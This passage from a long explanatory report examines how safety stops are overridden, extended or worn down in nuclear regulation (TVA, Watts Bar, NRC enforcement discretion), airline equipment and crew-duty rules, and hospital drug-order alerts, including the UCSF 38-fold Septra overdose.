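The NRC used the rule against TVA in a case that did not involve the Watts Bar operators. In 2018 a manager in TVA's licensing department complained that several colleagues were harassing her. TVA's lawyers investigated and found against two of them, both of whom had raised safety concerns. TVA put one on paid leave for 83 days, and he resigned to take another job. It dismissed the other in January 2019. NRC staff believed that the complaint and the investigation had been a pretext for punishing the two employees, which TVA denied. In October 2020 the NRC fined TVA $606,942 (*Order Imposing Civil Penalty*, 2020). The fine was unusually large. Utility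 Dive reported that the penalties the NRC proposed from 2014 to 2018 had totaled an average of just over $200,000 a year.

In its *Memorandum and Order* (2021), the Atomic Safety and Licensing Board, a panel of NRC judges, rejected most of the case. The judges held that the regulation covers only retaliation that changes a person's pay or other terms of employment, and that a colleague's complaint, an investigation and paid leave do not. NRC staff had proposed a broader test of whether the company's action would discourage a reasonable worker from raising concerns. The judges answered that Congress had written wider protection into other laws but not this one. They also asked how an employer could know, without investigating, whether a harassment complaint was retaliation.

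The judges allowed the claim about the dismissal to go to a hearing, although they called the evidence so far "scant". Five days later the NRC withdrew the whole case, including the fine. No court or panel ever decided whether TVA had dismissed the employee for raising safety concerns. The NRC had sought roughly $1.5 million in penalties from TVA in the two cases, and about a fifth of that remained.

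Under this reading of the rule, nearly three months of paid leave does not count as retaliation, even though it could easily discourage an employee's colleagues from speaking up. The rule might have protected the Watts Bar shift manager if TVA had demoted or dismissed him for refusing to continue, but it did not stop a senior manager from arguing with him until he changed his mind.

### Did the culture recover?

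TVA had promised to fix similar problems before. The NRC put the company under a binding order about its work environment in 2009, and issued another in July 2017 after finding that TVA had violated the first order. According to the Chattanoogan's *NRC Issues TVA Confirmatory Order*, from November 2014 to August 2016 TVA failed to check properly whether disciplinary action at Watts Bar complied with the rules on retaliation.

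TVA's Inspector General reported in April 2017 that the chilled environment persisted. *Watts Bar Lacks a Proper Safety Culture*, by the nuclear engineer Dave Lochbaum (2017), summarized the findings for the Union of Concerned Scientists, which is often critical of the industry. In the maintenance department, 36% of workers felt free to report problems, and 91% had seen behaviour that was bad for safety. In the office where employees were supposed to take their concerns, 75% of the staff did not feel safe raising their own. That office had replaced the words "chilled work environment" with "degraded" in the report of an outside investigation. None of the 51 corrective actions TVA had identified applied to its top managers.

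The department surveys date from 2016, soon after the NRC's letter, so they cannot show what changed over the following year. Lochbaum also gives no headcounts, and a percentage for a small office may represent only a few people.

Later evidence is more favourable but less specific. In October 2019 TVA told the NRC that it had met the conditions for closing the matter. That December, NRC inspectors wrote that Watts Bar "continued to make progress", and the agency's annual assessment in March 2020 was similar. Progress on a list of corrective actions is weaker evidence than a change in how objections are handled. It would be more useful to know how often shift managers have refused the outage centre since 2015 and whether their superiors accepted the refusals.

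## Permitted exceptions that expire: aircraft defects, crew hours and reactor limits

At Watts Bar, someone cancelled a restriction on heating the reactor by writing "N/A" beside a step in the procedure. Some industries instead decide in advance who may set a stop aside, on what conditions and for how long. Airlines can fly with certain equipment broken and keep a delayed crew on duty past its normal limit. Nuclear plants can ask to run for a few hours or days beyond a repair deadline. Each exception ends at a set time, and the stop then applies again unless someone grants another.

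### Flying with broken equipment

In principle, everything installed on an airliner has to work before takeoff. An airline may still fly with certain faults if they are on its *minimum equipment list*, which the FAA has to approve. Not every flight needs all the equipment. For example, a flight that stays clear of ice does not need de-icing equipment, and an aircraft that lands in daylight can do without a landing light. The FAA's *Development and Use of an Operator's MEL, NEF Program, and CDL* (2023) explains how these lists work.

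For each type of aircraft, a board of specialists starts from the manufacturer's proposal and draws up a master list of faults the aircraft may fly with. Each airline bases its own list on the master and may make it stricter but not more lenient. If a fault is not on the list, the aircraft stays on the ground. An entry can also carry conditions, such as a maximum altitude or a check by a mechanic before departure. Anyone who wants to add an item has to tell the FAA, among other things, what the next most critical failure would be.

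People can therefore decide whether a fault would be tolerable long before it occurs, without the pressure of waiting passengers. Thiokol's engineers, by contrast, had less than an hour to prepare their case.

Each listed fault has a repair category. The table shows the deadline in each category for a fault that a crew records at 10 a.m. on 26 January.

| Category | Time for repair | Deadline in the example | After the airline's own extension |
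|---|---|---|---|
| A | Set separately for each item | Varies | Not available |
| B | 3 days | End of 29 January | End of 1 February |
| C | 10 days | End of 5 February | End of 15 February |
| D | 120 days | End of 26 May (25 May in a leap year) | Not available |

The day of discovery does not count, so the airline in the example gets 14 hours on top of the three or ten days. It may extend a category B or C deadline once without the FAA's approval, by no more than the original period, and should tell the FAA within 24 hours. Any further extension needs approval, as does any extension in category A or D. The FAA can take away an airline's power to extend deadlines if the airline abuses it.

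The second request for the same repair therefore goes to someone who does not lose money while the aircraft is grounded. One could call this a *wear-down threshold*, though the term is not standard in the industry. It is a preset number or rate of challenges or overrides at which someone else must take over the case or the stop must be reviewed.

Each fault has its own deadline, but an aircraft can have several faults at once, and one can make another more dangerous. The FAA expects a supervisor to review how many repairs each aircraft is waiting for and why they are late. It relies on that review and on the staff's awareness of combined faults, rather than on a maximum number of faults per aircraft.

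### Extending a crew's day

Part 117 of the US aviation regulations limits the working hours of passenger airline pilots. A pilot's *flight duty period* runs from reporting for work until the aircraft parks after the last flight. Its maximum length depends on the starting time and the number of flights. The limit is nine hours for a pilot who starts between midnight and 3:59 a.m. and makes one or two flights, according to *Table B to Part 117* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations. The maximum may be 30 minutes shorter for pilots who have not adjusted to the local time zone, according to the pilots' union handbook, ALPA's *Guide to Part 117 Flight-Time Limitations and Rest Requirements* (2019).

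Suppose a crew reports at 3:30 a.m. for two flights, so it must finish by 12:30 p.m. An unforecast storm delays the second flight before takeoff, and the airline expects the aircraft to park at 1:45 p.m. Under *Flight duty period extensions*, a section of Part 117, the captain and the airline may together extend the crew's day by up to two hours, here until 2:30 p.m. The flight can go ahead with a 75-minute extension.

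Because the extension is longer than 30 minutes, the airline has to report it to the FAA within ten days. The pilots cannot have another extension of more than 30 minutes until they have had at least 30 consecutive hours off duty. If another storm would make them 40 minutes late the next day, the airline has to find a different crew or cancel the flight.

The two-hour limit applies only to delays that arise before takeoff. A crew that runs late in the air may stay on duty for as long as it takes to land safely at the destination or an alternate airport because, unlike a tired crew on the ground, it cannot stop work.

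An extension does not oblige anyone to fly. Part 117, *Flight and Duty Limitations and Rest Requirements*, requires each pilot to state before a flight that he or she is fit for duty, and forbids the airline to let a pilot continue after reporting being too tired. A first officer can therefore stop a flight without persuading the captain, which Ahluwalia could not do at Mangalore. But the shift manager at Watts Bar also had the authority to refuse, and he gave in when a senior manager pressed him.

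According to a letter to the FAA's lawyers, one airline changed a flight's destination before takeoff and asked the pilot for 45 minutes on top of an earlier extension. The airline believed it could keep asking for extensions if the flight number stayed the same, the pilot was fit and the extensions totaled no more than two hours. The letter's author thought the rule barred a second extension before the pilot had a 30-hour rest. The airline's interpretation would still limit the pilot's hours, but would let it keep asking as the pilot got more tired.

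Airlines could also cause emergencies through poor planning. The rule allows extensions only for "unforeseen operational circumstances", and the FAA's *Title 14 CFR Part 117 Flight Duty Period and Flight Time Limitation* (2026) gives the example of an airline that could have foreseen a storm but did not check the weather reports. The airline would then have 30 days to correct its procedures, and the FAA could check whether such extensions had become less common as a result.

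An extension of 30 minutes or less does not have to be reported and does not count toward the limit of one. A flight could therefore finish 25 minutes late every day without triggering either control, although the airline would have difficulty justifying the delay as unforeseen each time, and pilots would eventually reach Part 117's weekly or monthly limits on duty time. FAA inspectors do not have to log reports of longer extensions in their action-tracking system if no follow-up is needed, so a count from that system may omit extensions that inspectors accepted without further questions.

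### Running a reactor past a repair deadline

A US reactor's operating licence includes *technical specifications*, which list the equipment that has to work and how long the plant may run without it, known as the *completion time*. If the operators cannot fix the equipment in time, they usually have to shut the reactor down by a further deadline. Completion times are based on engineering judgement, typical repair times and sometimes calculations of risk, according to the NRC's *Notices of Enforcement Discretion* (2023).

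In January 2025 one of the four emergency diesel generators at the Hope Creek plant in New Jersey was out of action. These generators power essential equipment if the plant loses grid power. The technical specifications required the reactor to be in hot shutdown, switched off but still hot, by 9:35 p.m. on Friday 31 January. In a telephone call with the NRC at 8:30 p.m., the plant's owner, PSEG, asked for another 28 hours, until 1:35 a.m. on Sunday, and the NRC agreed.

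The NRC did so through a *notice of enforcement discretion*, a decision not to enforce part of a plant's licence for a stated period. The plant still breaks its licence, but the NRC does not penalize it. The plant's owner has to request the notice, and the head of the NRC's regional office decides, with the agreement of headquarters. Both sides then have to put their positions in writing within two working days of each other. PSEG sent its letter on Monday, and the NRC's list of notices gives Wednesday 5 February as the confirmation date.

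The owner has to explain why it could not reasonably have avoided the problem and why there is no time to amend the licence instead. It also has to show that it understands the cause, that it will probably finish the repair in time and that its compensating measures will work. The original deadline stays in force while the NRC considers the request, so an owner that cannot make its case in time has to shut down the reactor.

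The owner must also show that the exception adds almost no risk. It can do this by calculation:

added risk = (rate of core damage with the equipment missing − normal rate) × time

The guideline for the added risk is 5×10⁻⁷, or 1 in 2 million. Since 28 hours is about 0.0032 of a year, a 28-hour request meets the guideline if the missing equipment raises the rate of core damage by no more than

5×10⁻⁷ / 0.0032 ≈ 1.6×10⁻⁴ per year

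For a five-day request, the increase could be less than a quarter of that. The guideline is not a strict limit, and the NRC also makes its own estimate. In 2001, the NRC agreed to a seven-week delay at Davis-Besse without using this procedure. It put the risk of those extra weeks at ten times the guideline.

The NRC says that requests for more than five days should be rare, although elsewhere in the same guidance it asks owners to justify anything over 72 hours. An owner cannot use a notice for planned maintenance or to excuse a past violation. It also cannot ask for one if the NRC has already refused, on technical grounds, to change the licence for the same issue, which stops it from using an urgent deadline to reopen that decision.

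After granting a notice, the NRC publishes its letter and has an inspector follow up. It can withdraw the notice at any time and can still penalize the owner for any violation that led to the request.

On 20 February, operators at Hope Creek found water in the diesel generator's lubricating oil and again declared the generator out of action. The NRC (2025) sent a special inspection team because the problem had come back within three weeks. In September, the NRC's *Hope Creek Generating Station* (2025) concluded that PSEG had failed to identify and correct the fault promptly. It rated the failure "white", the second-lowest of four levels of seriousness. The exception had expired on time, but the repair had not lasted. PSEG had probably not understood the cause of the fault as well as the procedure required.

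### When shutting down adds risk

Plant owners argue that shutting down can be dangerous, and the NRC partly agrees. It regards steady operation at power and cold shutdown as the two safest conditions for a reactor, and recognizes that moving between them can increase risk. To shut down, operators have to change the reactor's power, temperature and cooling arrangements, then reverse those changes to restart. The Watts Bar crew lost control of the water level during a startup. If a repair needs one more day, running steadily for that day may be safer than shutting down and starting up again.

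A shutdown can also harm people outside the plant, because the grid may depend on the reactor's electricity during a heatwave or storm, when a blackout can be dangerous. By contrast, an airliner with a broken part poses little danger while it stays at the gate, so an airline's case for flying it rests mainly on cost and inconvenience.

The argument is true of almost every unplanned shutdown, so on its own it could justify almost any exception. The NRC therefore requires an assessment of the particular plant and period. An owner that asks for an exception because of severe weather must name the official at a government body or independent authority who declared the emergency. The NRC can then check the claim with someone outside the company.

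Another regulation, 10 CFR 50.54(x), lets operators depart from the licence without asking first if an emergency requires immediate action to protect the public. Suppose a pipe breaks and the quickest way to get water to the fuel is through a valve that must stay closed under the licence. The operators may open it if they see no equally protective option within the rules. A licensed senior operator must approve the decision, and the plant must notify the NRC within an hour. This clause is unlikely to create production pressure because it does not allow a plant to keep running just to avoid the cost of a shutdown.

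### Do expiry dates prevent wear-down?

When an exception expires, the stop returns unless someone renews the exception. That helps, but the O-ring waivers before Challenger show that it is not enough. Each waiver expired when the shuttle landed, but Mulloy could keep issuing new ones, with no limit on their number and no rule sending later ones to someone else. The airline rules have both protections for longer extensions.

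Reactor exceptions are easier to count because the NRC publishes them. The figures below come from its *NOEDs Issued to Power Reactor Licensees*, which covers 2000 to early December 2025, and exclude 54 entries from July 2002 that name individual operators at the Dresden plant.

| Years | Entries | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–2003 | 61 | 15 |
| 2004–2010 | 19 | 3 |
| 2011–2014 | 28 | 7 |
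| 2015–2019 | 8 | 2 |
| 2020–2025 | 16 | 3 |

These exceptions have become less common across the industry since the early 2000s, and with more than 90 reactors in the country, three a year is hardly routine. But part of the fall may be due to looser limits. Some plants' licences now let them calculate a longer completion time from their current level of risk, and the NRC expects those plants to need a notice only in exceptional cases.

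The list marks only two of the 132 entries as denied. Owners often discuss a problem informally with the NRC first, and if they then decide not to apply, the NRC needs no further record. The few denials therefore don't show that the NRC approves nearly every idea owners raise. The NRC's *Final Supporting Statement for Notices of Enforcement Discretion* (2023) estimates an average of four requests a year, as does its *Information Collection* (2026).

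Some owners have requested exceptions much more often than others. Wolf Creek, a single reactor in Kansas, received eight notices and one refusal between 2007 and 2024, while the average US reactor has received one or two notices since 2000. Three of Wolf Creek's requests came in 2013, and the NRC refused the third. The list does not include the fault behind each request, so the requests may have been unrelated. Owners have to explain earlier instances of the same issue, but a badly maintained plant might have a different fault each time, so the procedure could miss a wider problem. The risk guideline also applies to each request separately, so ten exceptions at the limit would add ten times the risk of one.

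At the Turkey Point plant in Florida, a temporary exception led to a permanent change. On 10 July 2014 its owner, Florida Power & Light, applied to raise the 100°F limit on the temperature of the plant's cooling water. The water passed that limit on 20 July. Under the technical specifications, the company then had 12 hours to switch off both reactors and 36 hours to cool them down. It asked the NRC for a notice, arguing that the grid needed the reactors while demand for electricity was high, and the NRC granted one.

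That notice was due to expire at 6 p.m. on 30 July. The water was still near or above the limit, so on 29 July the company asked the NRC for ten more days. The NRC extended the notice while it finished reviewing the application. In August the NRC raised the limit to 104°F. The change had already taken effect when the NRC (2014) invited requests for a public hearing, with a deadline in October.

The new limit may well have been safe. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Turkey Point Nuclear Plant in Hot Water* accepted that the plant could still remove enough heat and had not compromised its safety margins, but objected that the fast review had cut short the public's opportunity to comment. Since the NRC had an engineering case for the higher limit, raising it was not wear-down in the strict sense.

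The order of events still put pressure on the reviewers. If they had refused the application or taken too long, two reactors would have had to shut down in the middle of a Florida summer. Boeing's 40 finished sets of wings put similar pressure on the FAA. An expiry date can therefore put pressure on whoever decides on a renewal, especially if stopping would be expensive or dangerous.

The NRC has also made a temporary exception to rules it plans to abolish. Pham (2026), in *Enforcement Guidance Memorandum (EGM) 2025-002, Enforcement Discretion Not to Cite Certain Violations*, told NRC staff not to cite plants for breaking certain rules on reporting non-emergency events. The exception was to last until 23 November 2026 or until new regulations removed those rules, whichever came first. That date was also the deadline for completing the rewrite of the NRC's regulations that President Trump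 had ordered in May 2025. The exception covered paperwork rather than reactor equipment, so the direct risk was probably small. But inspectors did not have to record when a plant used it, so it would be hard to find out later how often this happened.

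## Drug-order warnings in hospitals

The NRC lets a reactor run past a licence limit about three times a year across the whole US nuclear industry. Doctors who order drugs on a computer override safety warnings many times a day, usually with one click, which the software records. Researchers have therefore counted hundreds of thousands of overrides, examined whether the doctors were right, and tested what happens when a warning is harder to override.

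### How the warnings work

When a doctor orders a drug, the hospital's software compares the order with the patient's record and a database of drug information. It may find that the patient is allergic to the drug, already takes it, or takes another drug that interacts with it. It can also check the dose and whether the drug suits the patient's age and kidney function. If it finds a problem, the software shows a warning.

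Most warnings are soft stops, which the doctor can override. At Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center in Baltimore, for example, the doctor could click "Override" to place the order anyway or "Erase Order" to cancel it. A single order there could set off as many as 21 warnings (Knight, Maygers and colleagues, 2019, *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts*). Most kinds of warning appeared together in one window, in the same font and colour. A hard stop blocks the order until the doctor does something more demanding, such as consulting a pharmacist (*Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety*).

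Many warnings are false alarms because the software has too little information about the patient. At Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, the software often warned of a dangerous combination when a doctor was switching a patient from one blood thinner to another, because it counted the old drug as still active. A recorded allergy to a pill that combined two painkillers could set off a warning about either painkiller alone.

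### How often clinicians override, and how often they are right

Nanji and colleagues studied three years of warnings at a 793-bed teaching hospital. *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients* (2019), a summary on AHRQ PSNet, a US health agency's patient-safety site, reports nearly 340,000 overrides. Clinicians (doctors and others who prescribe) overrode 73.3% of the warnings about allergies, interactions and duplicate drugs. The researchers judged about 60% of overrides appropriate. Very roughly, out of every 100 warnings, clinicians accepted 27, overrode 44 appropriately and overrode 29 inappropriately.

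The average hides large differences between kinds of warning.

| Warning | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|
| Patient already has this drug | 98% |
| Allergy | 96.5% |
| Hospital prefers a different drug | 82.5% |
| Drug unsuitable for the patient's age | 26.4% |
| Drug unsuitable for the patient's kidneys | 2.2% |

A later study covered six intensive care units at Brigham and Women's from July 2016 to April 2017, where clinicians overrode 88.5% of 24,231 warnings. Two pharmacists compared 2,448 of the overrides with criteria set in advance and judged 81.6% of them appropriate. When the patient then received the drug, there were 16.5 possible or definite injuries per 100 inappropriate overrides, against 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones. The researchers were sure that the drug was the cause in only four of the 56 injuries. One patient, whose heart rhythm was already abnormal, had a cardiac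 arrest after a clinician overrode a warning about adding another drug, and died a few days later. The drug may or may not have been the cause.

A high override rate can be a sensible response to bad warnings. Brigham and Women's replaced its home-built software with a commercial product in 2015. In 2017 and 2018, its clinicians overrode all 37,100 warnings to adjust a dose for the patient's kidney function, EHRIntelligence reported. Reviewers judged 90.5% of those overrides appropriate, because only 12.5% of the warnings were appropriate. Nanji and colleagues had earlier found that most overrides of kidney warnings were inappropriate. In the Boston intensive care units, about half of the overridden kidney warnings concerned electrolytes such as potassium, which the hospital's old software had not warned about.

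Some figures in recent papers come from older research. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* reports override rates as high as 90% or more, and *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* gives a range of 49% to 96%. That range comes from a 2006 review, which Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) also cite in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*. In *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing*, Bell, Garfield and colleagues (2018) directly observed prescribing on three heart wards at an English hospital and found an override rate of 69%, though they saw only 199 warnings.

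Newer data exist for narrower kinds of warning. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 warnings, from 2020 to 2024, that a patient's genes might make certain common painkillers riskier. Clinicians overrode 37% of them overall, but 60% for patients who had already had such a painkiller and 4% for everyone else. They probably took earlier use as a sign that the patient could tolerate the drug. In hospital wards they accepted 86% of these warnings, so low acceptance is not inevitable.

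### Overload or loss of sensitivity?

When clinicians stop paying attention to warnings, people usually call it *alert fatigue* and attribute it to repetition. AHRQ PSNet's *Alert Fatigue* describes it as growing with exposure, and the paper on shared decision support describes clinicians becoming "desensitized". Ancker and colleagues pointed out that people were giving two different explanations and that hardly anyone had tested either.

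The first is *overload*, in which clinicians receive so many warnings, many of them useless, that they cannot pick out the ones that matter. The second is *loss of sensitivity*, in which a warning works best when new and weakens as people grow used to it, however useful it is. A hospital should remove useless warnings if the problem is overload, and retire old warnings or change how they look if it is loss of sensitivity.

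The researchers used records from 112 family doctors and nurse practitioners at a network of health centres in and around New York, from January 2010 to June 2013. In that time the software produced about 326,000 drug warnings and 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as a vaccination that was due. The typical clinician accepted about a fifth of the reminders and almost none of the drug warnings.

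To test for overload, the researchers compared clinicians with one another. They measured the amount of work by counting patients and visits, and its complexity mainly by how ill the patients were and how many reminders came up per visit. They could not check by hand which of the more than a million reminders were useless, so they counted repeats, which were warnings or reminders that the same clinician had already received for the same patient that year. About a quarter of reminders and a third of drug warnings were repeats.

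Workload made no difference to acceptance. But clinicians were about 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional reminder per visit, and about 10% less likely for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of repeats. These are relative changes, so from an acceptance rate of 25%, one more reminder per visit goes with a rate of about 17.5%, and two more with about 12%. Clinicians at the 75th percentile for repeats (35%) would accept about a third fewer reminders than those at the 25th (16.5%).

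Clinicians also accepted drug warnings less often when the warnings were repeated, but this result was much weaker. They already accepted fewer than 1% of drug warnings, so the rate had little room to fall, and the link with repeats was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for other factors.

To test whether clinicians grew less sensitive to reminders, the researchers followed six that the health centres introduced during the study. If clinicians were getting used to them, acceptance should have peaked early and then dropped. That happened with one, a reminder about flu vaccination for patients over 65, but probably because many patients had been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the season. Acceptance of two others rose slowly for about six months and then declined slowly, and the remaining three showed no clear pattern.

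The study therefore supports overload as an explanation but does not support the common claim that repetition alone wears clinicians down. Clinicians were less likely to accept a reminder that came back for the same patient, usually with nothing new in it, but not less likely to accept one after seeing the same kind month after month for different patients. According to an AHRQ PSNet summary of the study, overrides were unrelated to "repeated exposure to the same alert", which is true only of repetition across different patients.

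Loss of sensitivity may still happen elsewhere. Six reminders are a small sample, and none was a drug warning. Ancker and colleagues cite an earlier study in which responses to notices about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. The overload result is also uncertain, because clinicians who receive more reminders may differ in ways that the records do not capture. Acceptance of the gene-based painkiller warnings stayed between 60% and 66% for five years, which is evidence against loss of sensitivity, although the clinicians receiving them may have changed.

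Once a clinician had overridden an alert for a patient, the chance of overriding a repeat was 88% for reminders and 99.9% for drug warnings. This may have been habit, or the reason for the first override may still have applied. Either way, a second warning gave the patient almost no extra protection.

### A stop that worked too well

If doctors click past a soft stop, a hospital can make it harder to pass. Brian Strom of the University of Pennsylvania and colleagues tried this in a randomized trial at two teaching hospitals in Philadelphia. They tested it on orders for warfarin, a blood thinner, together with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, sold as Bactrim or Septra. Patients who take both are much more likely to bleed, and Strom considers this one of very few drug interactions that research has shown to matter, according to Penn Medicine, the university's health system.

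The researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to two groups. One group received what the researchers called a "nearly hard stop", which blocked the order unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both drugs. This was technically a soft stop, since nobody else had to agree, but overriding it was slow. For the other group, a pharmacist intervened as usual.

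| | Nearly hard stop | Usual practice |
|---|---|---|
| Orders that triggered the intervention | 194 | 148 |
| Clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes | 111 (57.2%) | 20 (13.5%) |

The trial began in August 2006, and the university's ethics board ended it after about six months. Four patients in the first group had experienced delays in getting a drug they needed at once, the antibiotic for two and warfarin for the other two. The delays lasted up to three days, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*. Penn Medicine says none of the four was harmed, but Fierce Healthcare's *How hard or soft should a computerized physician order entry alert be?* quotes Strom as saying the stop "actually hurt people".

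The same ethics board had at first rejected the trial because it was sure the hard stop would work and thought it unethical to leave the other group without one.

At the usual rate, clinicians would have dropped about 26 of the 194 orders, so the stop prevented roughly 85 more. It delayed urgent treatment four times, or about once for every 21 orders it prevented. Whether the benefit outweighed the delays depends on how many serious bleeds those 85 orders would have caused, but the main result counts orders, not bleeds. Clinicians also dropped some orders that patients needed. Even after the trial, about 300 patients a year at the university's hospitals received both drugs, sometimes for good reason. The hospitals went back to having a pharmacist call.

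The certification was supposed to let urgent cases through, but these four patients still did not get their drugs in time. Nuclear plants have a better arrangement for emergencies, since operators may depart from the licence first and notify the NRC within an hour. A hospital could similarly release a first dose at once and have a pharmacist review the order before the second.

### The 38-fold overdose

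Septra was also the drug in a 2013 overdose at a children's hospital run by the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). Pablo Garcia, a 16-year-old with a rare genetic disease, had come in for a routine colonoscopy. He should have taken one tablet of Septra that evening, but he took 38½.

The mistake began when a pharmacist asked the resident, a doctor in training, to change her original order so that the dose would be 160 milligrams. *Hope, hype and harm at the dawn of medicine's computer age* (Salber, 2015) explains that the order screen kept whichever unit the doctor had last used, which was milligrams per *kilogram* of body weight. The resident typed 160, meaning the whole dose, and the software multiplied it by the boy's weight. At 160 milligrams a tablet, 38½ tablets implies that he weighed about 38.5 kilograms.

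The software warned the resident of an overdose, and she clicked past the warning. Her colleagues had advised her to ignore such warnings, according to AHRQ PSNet. The software then warned the pharmacist, who also clicked past the warning. In *What Are the Dangers of Alert Fatigue?*, Robert Wachter, a senior doctor at UCSF who wrote a book about the case, says that UCSF's doctors received 30,000 on-screen warnings a month and its pharmacists 160,000, not counting the alarms from bedside monitors. *Why we still need human relationships in an era of digital medicine* (Seegert, 2015) reports that the software also did little to distinguish grave errors from trivial ones. The hospital's investigation found that the pharmacy was too busy and prone to distractions, according to KevinMD's *The downsides of automating health care* (2015).

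A robot packed the tablets and sent them to the ward. The nurse, Brooke Levitt, was filling in on a floor she did not know. The dose seemed large to her, and she thought of asking the head nurse, who was busy. GBH's *When Technology and Patient Care Collide* (2016) reports that she instead scanned the barcode, and the software confirmed that 39 tablets was the intended dose. The barcode check compared the tablets with the order, so it could not detect a mistake in the order. Levitt wondered whether the boy was in a research study. Salber adds that his mother had told him to expect a lot of pills before the procedure.

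Staff discovered the overdose after the patient complained of feeling "numb all over", according to The Hospitalist's *Potential Dangers of Using Technology in Healthcare* (2016). He had a seizure and stopped breathing, but recovered.

Three people had a chance to stop the dose, but their checks depended on one another. The pharmacist had just asked for the order to be corrected and may have expected it to be right. Levitt could reasonably assume that a doctor, a pharmacist and a computer had all approved it. Only the doctor and the pharmacist received a warning, and it was of a kind they dismissed all day.

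A hard stop would have suited this order better than it suited the orders in Philadelphia. Some patients urgently need warfarin and Septra together, but it is hard to imagine one who urgently needs 38 times the usual dose. Wachter has called for a "stop the line" culture, in which anyone who is unsure may halt a treatment without punishment. That might have helped Levitt, who was the only one to have doubts. But the operators at Watts Bar formally had the same right and gave it up under pressure.

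### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

Turning off all the warnings would be a mistake. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* reviewed 69 studies, nearly all of which reported better prescribing. Removing only the least useful warnings is more promising. Johns Hopkins Bayview did this in January 2014, when it switched off warnings about drug interactions of "intermediate" severity and kept the "severe" ones. Knight and colleagues studied the effects.

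| | Five months before | Five months after |
|---|---|---|
| Orders that set off at least one warning | 25.6% | 16.0% |
| Of these, orders that clinicians cancelled | 5.3% | 7.4% |
| Interaction warnings accepted* | 2.1% | 3.9% |
| Duplicate-drug warnings accepted* | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| Allergy warnings accepted* | 21.4% | 17.9% |

*Orders with a single warning only.

The hospital had hoped that clinicians would pay more attention to the warnings that remained. Clinicians accepted a larger share of the interaction warnings but still overrode 96% of them, even though all were now severe. Acceptance of the other kinds did not improve. Clinicians cancelled 2,884 orders after a warning, down from 3,249, so the hospital also lost some warnings that people had acted on. About 22,700 fewer orders set off a warning, or 62 for each cancellation lost. That looks like a good trade-off if the lost cancellations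 were mostly minor, but nobody measured harm to patients, and there was no comparison hospital.

Other evidence for removing irrelevant warnings is about as modest. In a study that Ancker and colleagues cite, pharmacists at a children's hospital overrode 93% of warnings before the hospital removed the irrelevant ones and 86% afterwards. When Brigham and Women's replaced its own carefully adjusted software with the commercial product, the number of warnings rose about fivefold, and clinicians overrode some kinds considerably more often.

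Less evidence supports requiring clinicians to give a reason for overriding a warning. At Brigham and Women's they could choose from up to six reasons, and in the intensive care study they had to give one only for allergy warnings. When they overrode an interaction warning, they gave a reason 28% of the time, most often "Will monitor", which they could select without planning to monitor anything in particular.

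Reasons are more useful for finding bad warnings. *Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts from “Inaccurate Warning” Overrides* (2018) examined one of the six reasons, "Inaccurate warning", in the same intensive care units. Only 22 of 493 clinicians ever chose it, for 268 of 26,501 overrides. Reviewers checked 93 of these and agreed with the clinician in 61 cases, including 40 of the 48 that involved allergies. But all 15 overrides of interaction warnings were wrong, because the warnings were accurate and applied to the patient.

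A systematic review supports sending some warnings to pharmacists instead of doctors. According to AHRQ PSNet, it concluded that giving the two groups different warnings did most to reduce alert fatigue. But UCSF's pharmacists were receiving five times as many warnings as its doctors, so simply redirecting warnings may only move the overload. In Strom's trial, the pharmacists' usual intervention led clinicians to drop the order less than a seventh of the time.

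A second sign-off fails if the second person can override the same warning just as easily. CRICO's *10 fold Dose Error Transferred with Patient Death Results* (2011) describes a patient who arrived at a rehabilitation centre with a mistaken order for ten times the intended dose of digoxin, a heart drug. The software warned the pharmacist that the dose exceeded the daily maximum. Policy required a call to the doctor who had ordered it, but the pharmacist overrode the warning without calling, and the patient died. The software provided only a soft stop, although the policy called for a hard one. In a case on AHRQ PSNet, a resident overrode a warning about phenytoin, an epilepsy drug, and the hospital pharmacy probably missed or overrode another. That hospital then changed the software's default from three doses a day to one, which removed the source of the error. People write up cases like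 these because the second check failed, so the cases don't show how often second checks succeed.

Reviewing the log of overrides can help a hospital identify which warnings to remove, harden or redirect. In one study, summarized by AHRQ PSNet, researchers reviewed antibiotic orders with overridden warnings, found overdoses that had reached patients, and used the results to remove some useless warnings. Screening can also find warnings that do not work as intended. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a suicide-risk warning that appeared because depression was on a patient's general problem list, whatever the reason for the hospital stay.

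Wachter proposes getting rid of any warning that people click past every time. But the override rate alone is a poor guide, because people also click past good warnings. Nearly all the overrides of kidney warnings that Nanji and colleagues studied were mistakes, so deleting those warnings would have made the mistakes harder to notice. It would be safer to require a review of any warning with a high override rate, to decide whether to delete it, improve it or turn it into a hard stop. Some experts have suggested that clinicians should accept at least 60% of warnings, but that figure is based on opinion, and a hospital with acceptance rates below 10% would have to review almost all its warnings at once.

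Someone also has to act on the log. When the 2018 study came out, Brigham and Women's was not yet routinely using "Inaccurate warning" overrides to adjust its warnings. Only one of the study's 48 allergy overrides led anyone to correct the patient's allergy record during the stay, so the next doctor to order the same drug could expect the same false alarm.

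## Bedside monitor alarms

A bedside monitor's alarm is a soft stop. The nurse who hears it should interrupt other work and check the patient, but can silence it without asking anyone. A doctor who overrides a drug-order warning usually doesn't have to deal with it again, but a monitor keeps measuring the patient and may sound again a minute later. Some monitors repeat a silenced alarm after a set time, and some pass an unanswered alarm to another nurse.

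### How a monitor raises an alarm

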